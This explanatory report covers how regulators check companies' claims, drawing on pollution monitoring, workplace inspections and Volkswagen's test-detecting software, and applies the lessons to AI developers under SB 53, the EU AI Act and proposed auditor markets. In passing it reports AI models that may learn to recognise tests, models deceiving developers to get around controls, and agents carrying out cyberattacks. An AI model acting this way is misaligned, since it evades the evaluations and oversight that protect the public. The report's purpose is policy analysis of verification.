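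A checker that the company did not choose may still be biased if the company can reward it in other ways. A 2026 conference paper, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studies Chinese cities whose air monitoring stations are run by outside firms. The cities did not choose these firms, and the firms did not work in their home cities. But a city could sign other contracts with its assigned firm, and the paper finds a clear drop in measured air pollution around the time that cities did so. The drop probably reflects biased monitoring rather than cleaner air, because signing a contract with the firm that measures pollution is unlikely to reduce it.

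### Workplace inspections at random

Inspectors often visit workplaces where something has already gone wrong, so a simple comparison can make inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by using inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but did not.

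Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected companies had 9% fewer injuries than the others and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. If both figures are right, the average injury cost about a fifth less, so inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, the inspected companies in the sample did slightly better on several of these measures. But with about 400 companies in each group, the study could have missed a small cost to business.

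This study compares a visit with no visit, not an inspector's findings with a company's report or surprise visits with announced ones. Companies in the comparison group could also have been visited, so the 9% doesn't include the effect of any care they took for fear of a visit. The programme as a whole may therefore have prevented more injuries than the study measured.

The injury figures came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs*. They are better evidence than the inspectors' own account of their success, but they leave out injuries for which nobody made a claim. The study also covered only companies with a single site, according to Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). A large company with many sites might respond differently,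 either by ignoring an inspection at one site or by applying what it learned there to all the others.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a large randomised trial that the same three researchers later ran on a federal inspection programme. The programme sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, so visits go to the places with the most to fix. But a regulator that chose workplaces using employers' own injury reports would also give employers a reason to report fewer injuries, much as penalties for reported incidents discouraged monitoring in the earlier example.

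### Cleaner air on monitored days

American counties must keep fine particles in the air below national limits. A county that exceeds them faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Local agencies measure the particles, but many of their stations sample only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes before the year begins. Sampling every sixth day costs about $21,000 a year per station, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling.

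*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution on the five days of each six-day cycle when monitors were off. Around the 1,193 stations on this schedule, the air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The satellite passed only once a day and measured all the air above squares ten kilometres wide, so its readings were an imprecise guide to pollution at ground level. But they were equally imprecise on all six days, and no natural cycle matches the six-day monitoring schedule.

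Zou found no such gap around stations that took samples every day, or around stations that measured pollutants that have no legal limit. The gap disappeared after 490 stations closed, mainly because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. So before the closures, cities seem to have been reducing pollution on monitored days without polluting more on other days to compensate.

The average gap is small, but it was more than 7% when it mattered more, after months in which particle levels had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a county kept up a 7% gap all year and ground-level particles followed the same pattern as the satellite's readings. If the county's true average was 15.5, its monitors would record about 14.6 and it would pass, even though every individual reading was accurate.

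Local governments may have helped to produce the gap. When they expect bad air, they can issue a public warning and ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The difference amounts to only about 100 warnings, but it shows how officials can lower pollution readings without tampering with the monitors.

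The study compares days with an announced check to days without one. Zou doubts that surprise checks would work well here, because someone has to visit the station to collect the filter, and the local government that does so may also have a reason to cheat. More frequent checks look more promising. At stations that took samples every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou still found signs of gaming at the ones far from a daily monitor.

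Whoever runs a monitor can also switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested for this by checking whether gaps in the data coincide with days when the local government had predicted bad air. At one suspected station in Jersey City, they found that the sampling rate was 33% lower on such days. In an interview with Resources Radio, Zou described how the American programme against acid rain discourages missing data. If too many readings are missing, the regulator fills the gaps with the highest value from the recent past, so a polluter gains nothing by losing its data. The programme's records are very nearly complete.

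### Volkswagen's diesels

A company can also defeat a test if it knows what the test looks like. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the EPA's explanation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars turned on their full emission controls only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the smaller engines produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health, and the larger engines up to nine times.

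The EPA's own tests had not revealed a problem because the cars' emissions were low in the laboratory. The first sign came from researchers at West Virginia University and the nonprofit that commissioned them, the International Council on Clean Transportation, neither of which had a role in enforcement. The researchers measured emissions from three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and the road and laboratory results did not match. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement by California's air quality regulator, CARB, describes how these results led CARB and the EPA to investigate. In September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

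The comparison is between a test with a known procedure and an unexpected measurement in ordinary use, made by people the company had not hired. The road measurements showed that something was wrong but not why, so the agencies had to question the company about its software to find the cause.

In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, on top of earlier settlements. Those two sums come to about $7,300 per car. As an illustration, if the company had expected only a 5% chance of getting caught when it decided whether to cheat, its expected penalty would have been about $365 per car. A week after it first accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for software designed to cheat emissions tests.

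This is a single case, and it is famous because the cheating was discovered. It shows that a standard test can miss cheating for years, but not how often that happens.

### Did checks lead to too much care?

None of these studies measures over-adoption. Duflo and colleagues come closest, with a rough estimate that the reform in Gujarat brought benefits of $7,300 per plant and cost $1,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they counted what plants spent on pollution equipment but not what it cost to run. Even if the average is right, some plants could have spent too much. The finding that inspections in California did not measurably harm companies could also hide some that spent too much.

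In the earlier model of noisy measurement, a developer did extra work to protect itself from an unlucky reading. Plants in Gujarat don't appear to have done this. If they had, those already near or below the limit would have cut their pollution further, but the lower three-quarters of the readings barely changed. These plants had little to fear from an unlucky reading, because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations. A company might behave differently if a narrow miss would block an entire product release.

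### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The lesson about who hires the checker applies directly to AI, where developers such as Anthropic choose and sometimes pay their own assessors. The trial in Gujarat suggests that the same assessor may report differently if someone else assigns and pays it. AI may differ from Gujarat's audit market because only a few organisations can assess frontier systems. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that in the United States this incentive has not reliably kept reports accurate without a regulator's oversight.

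The evidence on timing also applies to AI. A developer sets its own release date, so it knows roughly when outsiders will test a model, just as American cities know when the monitors will run. Unannounced checks of training records would be harder to prepare for. A regulator could also copy the acid rain programme and treat missing logs as evidence of the worst plausible result, so a developer would not gain by failing to keep them.

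Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The closest equivalent of measuring cars on the road is to examine what a model does in real use. This is difficult because users' conversations are private and because there is no agreed unit for measuring deception, as there is for nitrogen oxides.

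AI also changes faster than the industries in these studies. Volkswagen used its software for years, so measuring one car gave information about hundreds of thousands of others. A frontier model may be followed within months by one trained differently. By the time researchers finished a two-year trial like the one in Gujarat, the practices they tested might be out of date.

Counting harm is the hardest part to copy. A study needs about 1,850 injuries in the uninspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall in injuries at the usual level of statistical significance, assuming that injuries are independent of one another. If a regulator inspected five of ten frontier developers, and each of the other five had two serious incidents a year, collecting 1,850 incidents would take 185 years. Even if inspections halved the number of incidents, it would take nearly five years to have the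 same chance of detecting the change. Counting is useless for catastrophes, which might happen once or never.

Measuring whether developers' claims are true is much quicker. Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' readings with the engineers' without waiting for anyone to fall ill. A regulator could similarly compare what developers say about their training runs with the records of those runs. If the claims were false as often as the reports of auditors hired by the plants in Gujarat, a regulator making surprise checks of 50 runs would find about 14 false claims. If they were false only as often as the assigned auditors' reports, it would find about three.

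## What do AI laws make developers report, and what do they check?

A regulator needs the legal power to see a developer's training records before it can compare the developer's claims with them. Most of the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 rely instead on the developer's own reports, with fines for false ones. The European Commission can also demand evidence, and some American states are preparing for outside auditors, most of whom will start work in 2027 or later.

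### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, or have begun to. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for laboratory staff, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its model weights.

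A company that breaks its own framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a prohibited false statement faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If OpenAI's policy against grading chains of thought had been part of its framework, this exception would probably have covered any mistaken claim by the company that it was following the policy, but it would not have covered the breach itself.

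Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include deaths and injuries from loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Large developers also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

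CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar and reports that advocates of stricter rules want the requirement to cover events like the recent hackings by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. A high bar gives developers less reason to avoid looking for problems, since they can keep most of what they find to themselves. But it also means the state learns little about near misses.

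New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and publish more detailed frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The requirement for detail matters because each company writes the rules that bind it. A company can accidentally break a promise to hide the chain of thought from graders in every training run, but it can hardly break a vaguer promise to consider how training affects monitorability. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will accidentally break the specific promise and be caught by the state, making that promise costs it up to $100,000 in expected fines, which it could avoid by making the vague one. A large developer can easily afford that, but the state doesn't reward it for being specific.

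### Evidence on demand in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for developers whose models took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show that it complies in another way.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if the developer supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model.

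Companies that have signed the Code must normally bring in independent evaluators for each new model, unless it is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. If the assessment requires it and security allows, they may see the model's chain of thought, its internal activity, its training data and a version with few safeguards. This is much better access than outsiders have often had. Its purpose is to assess the model's risks. Evaluators could also use it to look for signs that the company skipped a training practice, but nobody has asked them to confirm that the company carried it out.

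The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must also explain the incident's root cause and send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The explanation may reveal that the developer neglected a safety practice, but only after an incident has occurred.

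Developers that don't sign may receive more requests for information and access to their models than those that do, because the Commission knows less about how they comply. Developers that sign accept a standard set of practices. This choice resembles Fryer's menu of two regulatory tracks, though both groups remain under the same law. But the Act doesn't set a minimum number of checks, so a developer's incentive to adopt a practice depends on how often it expects the Commission to use its powers.

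### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois's law, SB 315, is similar to SB 53 but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. In the release model, this would be an audit rate of 100%, so a careless developer would always be checked. The deterrent will be much weaker if the auditors mainly read the company's documents and don't examine its training records.

California enacted two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires an audit. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the state will designate some expert auditors as *independent verification organisations*. A company can pay one of these organisations market rates to assess it, but the payment can't depend on the result.

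The other law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who audits a company's controls over an AI system for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors must register with the state from January 2029. They can't audit their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the same matters in the previous 12 months.

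Each audit report must describe whether the company followed those of its internal safety protocols that fall within the audit's scope, and what the auditor couldn't examine. This comes close to direct verification, but the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to send it to the state.

Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought some of the deadlines forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

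A company might pay for a voluntary audit to protect itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact that the company had an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the meaning of this phrase unclear, but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

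Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages, and a good audit would reduce this by a fifth. The audit would save the developer $4 million and cost $1 million. If only developers that follow their frameworks can get a good audit, this adds $3 million to the adoption cutoff. The incentive grows with the damages a developer expects to pay, so it is weakest for harms that nobody is likely to trace to the developer.

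There is no comparable federal statute. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

| Rules | What developers report | What supports the report | Closest case in the models |
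|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety framework, critical incidents, summaries of internal risks | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; protection for whistleblowers | Statement of conduct |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Safety measures, test results, serious incidents | Outside evaluators; the Commission's powers to demand evidence; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Statement of conduct and test results, with a check at the Commission's discretion |
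| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | A more detailed framework; incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Statement of conduct |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar to SB 53 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Checked practice, if auditors examine the right records |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, signed in September 2026 | Nothing to the state from developers | Voluntary audits under rules on independence | Signal that a developer can choose to send |
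| White House accord, September 2026 | No legal duty | A promise of internal controls and an external auditor | Promise without a penalty |

Under SB 53 and the AI Act, developers don't have to wait for permission to release a system, as they do in the release model. Their reward for adopting a practice therefore has to come from avoiding fines, lawsuits, bad publicity or an order to withdraw the system.

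### A developer that ignores its own framework

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion publishes a framework in which it promises to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. Doing this properly would cost $2 million a year. The developer decides not to do it but continues to publish the promise.

In California, the developer has broken SB 53, but the state may never find out. No inspector visits the developer, and the breach isn't a critical safety incident, so the developer doesn't have to report it. An employee might reveal it, or an outside evaluator might notice it if the developer has given them access to training records. If there is a 20% chance that the state learns of the breach and proves it, the expected fine for a single violation is at most $0.2 million, a tenth of what the developer saves.

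If courts counted each of 20 training runs as a separate violation, the maximum fine would rise to $20 million and the expected fine to $4 million, which is more than the practice costs. New York's law would put the developer in a similar position, with higher fines for repeat violations.

The European Commission could demand the training records without waiting for an incident or a tip. If the chance of discovery were the same 20%, the maximum fine of 3% would cost the developer $60 million on average. A fine one-twentieth that size would cost it $3 million on average, still enough to make the practice worth adopting. The Commission may be less likely to discover the breach, but even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would make adoption worthwhile.

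Illinois's auditors would have a chance to find the breach every year. A voluntary audit in California might also find it, but the developer could decline to commission one or exclude training from it. If an auditor did find the breach, the developer could withhold the report. The auditor must keep the evidence for at least ten years, so someone who sued the developer might eventually obtain it.

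The White House accord also provides for an auditor who might find out, but it adds no fine. Under all these rules, a developer's largest cost could come from a lawsuit over actual harm. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A developer that had ignored its own framework would probably have a harder time defending against such a suit.

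### Employees who know

An employee may know for certain what an auditor would have to infer from records. SB 53 therefore bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing risk for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't need proof. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation.

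An older California law protects other employees who report a violation of any statute. Because SB 53 makes a company's framework binding, an engineer who sees colleagues ignoring the framework can report a violation without having to show that it endangers the public. A vague framework weakens this protection too. If the company never promised to hide the chain of thought from graders, an engineer who notices that graders can read it may have no violation to report.

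If ten employees know that their company has dropped a practice, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If only two employees know, it falls to about 10%. In the release model, a 35% audit rate was enough to make a $40 million practice worth adopting, because a developer that got caught lost its release. Under SB 53, a 40% chance of exposure adds at most $0.4 million in expected fines for a single violation. Employee tips are therefore a good way to detect a breach, but the penalty may be too small to prevent it.

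Whistleblower protection would not have revealed OpenAI's accidental grading any sooner, because employees can't report what they don't know about. It works better when a company deliberately abandons a practice, because the people who make that decision and carry it out know about it.

The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Neither SB 53 nor the older California law lists journalists or private evaluators among the permitted recipients. After the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, an employee who notices a breach could reasonably worry that mentioning it to a visiting assessor is riskier than reporting it to the attorney general. Kodama and Chen recommend talking to a lawyer first.

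In Europe, companies that have signed the Code promise not to retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection. The European AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report that their firm has broken its rules. Such reports could expose an auditor that overlooks problems to keep a client.

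### Should developers choose their auditors?

Many of these rules leave open who will check developers. The state could decide what level of safety it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls this a regulatory market. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compares his version to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation.

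The argument for private verifiers is that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Private verifiers can hire specialists, develop new tests and compete to improve them. They might understand a practice such as separating graders from the chain of thought before a legislature could write a rule about it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them from liability. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have gone further by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits, but Newsom signed a version without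 that protection.

The main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, warns that this would give verifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. Competition could make this worse, because a verifier can win customers by being lenient as well as by being good at its job.

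In the release model, who chooses the verifier could determine whether a developer adopts a safety practice. A $40 million practice was worth adopting once the chance of detection reached 35%. Suppose five verifiers detect 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80% of developers that lack the practice, and the developers know these rates. A developer without the practice will choose the first verifier, whose 20% is too low to make adoption worthwhile. If the state assigned verifiers at random, the average chance of detection would be 54%, which would be enough. The randomised trial in Gujarat is evidence that assigning and paying auditors centrally can make their reports more honest.

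Even an honest verifier can depend on a developer. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator may have no better tool, but it then relies on help from the developer it is investigating. A METR employee, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the laboratories so they can continue working with them.

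The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the mistake. In the example of Fryer's menu, an insurer that mistook the risky developer for the safe one might charge $5 million to cover a 10% chance of a $400 million accident, an expected loss of $40 million. An insurer would therefore have a strong reason to check a developer's practices, whereas an auditor paid a fixed fee might risk only its reputation.

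Insurance works less well for the largest risks. If a policy paid at most $100 million, the insurer's expected loss from the risky developer would fall to $10 million, and it would have less reason to investigate. Raising the limit wouldn't help much for a catastrophe that exceeded the insurer's own capital, because the insurer couldn't pay the full claim. It is also doubtful that insurers would sell these policies, given their recent attempts to exclude AI liabilities.

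California may keep private verifiers but take the choice away from developers. In November 2026, a panel that included Hadfield recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent verification during training, development and deployment. Compulsory checks during training could cover practices that a test of the finished model would miss. Baseline standards would also reduce what a company gains from writing a vague framework.

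The panel also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Most of the panel's recommendations would need legislation, and legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

### How to pay a private regulator

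Even an auditor that the state has assigned may do as little work as possible if its fee is the same whatever it finds. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay private regulators to do the job well. In the model, each regulator first decides whether to spend money on good tests and staff. Developers see this decision, then choose whether to develop their systems safely or save time by skipping precautions.

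A thorough regulator detects 60% of unsafe developers in the main example, while a lax one detects none. Being thorough costs the regulator 1 unit of profit. The government has 1.2 units to spend on each regulator, and Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying it:

- A *bounty* pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe developer.
- A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator let an unsafe developer through.

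Many developers will probably be careful only if they face a thorough regulator. A bounty fails with these developers, because a thorough regulator makes them behave and then has nobody to catch. It spends 1 and earns nothing, so it does better by being lax, and the developers go back to skipping precautions. The vigilant incentive pays the thorough regulator 1.2, which leaves it with 0.2 after its costs. A lax regulator loses the payment because its developers are unsafe and it doesn't notice.

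| How developers behave | Bounty: thorough regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant incentive: thorough regulator | Vigilant incentive: lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The vigilant incentive can still fail in the other two cases. If all developers are safe whatever the regulator does, a lax regulator keeps the full payment, and regulators may become complacent until some developers start skipping precautions again. If all developers are always unsafe, even a thorough regulator will probably lose its payment. In the model, developers compete in pairs, and the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both, which happens 36% of the time.

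In this last case, the government could make thoroughness worthwhile for regulators by raising the payment above about 2.8. But Bova and colleagues warn that large payments also attract thorough regulators to low-risk areas where society would prefer developers to move faster. In their example, a detection rate of around 60% best matched what developers did to what was good for society, and a much higher rate also led to too much caution. This over-adoption resembles the overshoot in the release model.

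Bova and colleagues describe a market in which developers choose their regulators, but their model matches each developer with a regulator without letting it choose. The result therefore doesn't answer the objection about developers choosing their own regulators. It fits better with the California panel's suggestion that the state assign auditors.

The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover what the regulator missed. In the model, the government always does. If it discovered only a quarter of the failures, a lax regulator would keep its payment three times out of four, so the payment would have to exceed 4 units, rather than 1, to make thoroughness worthwhile.

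The threat of losing a licence could replace part of that payment. Suppose the government still paid 1.2 and discovered a quarter of the failures. A regulator would then choose to be thorough if losing its licence would cost it more than 2.8 units of future profit. SB 813 contains a weak version of this threat. Its verifiers earn a market fee that doesn't depend on their findings, but the state must develop procedures for suspending or removing those that make material misrepresentations or whose competence is in doubt. To use these procedures effectively, the state will need a way to discover the failures, such as having its own inspectors repeat a sample of the audits.
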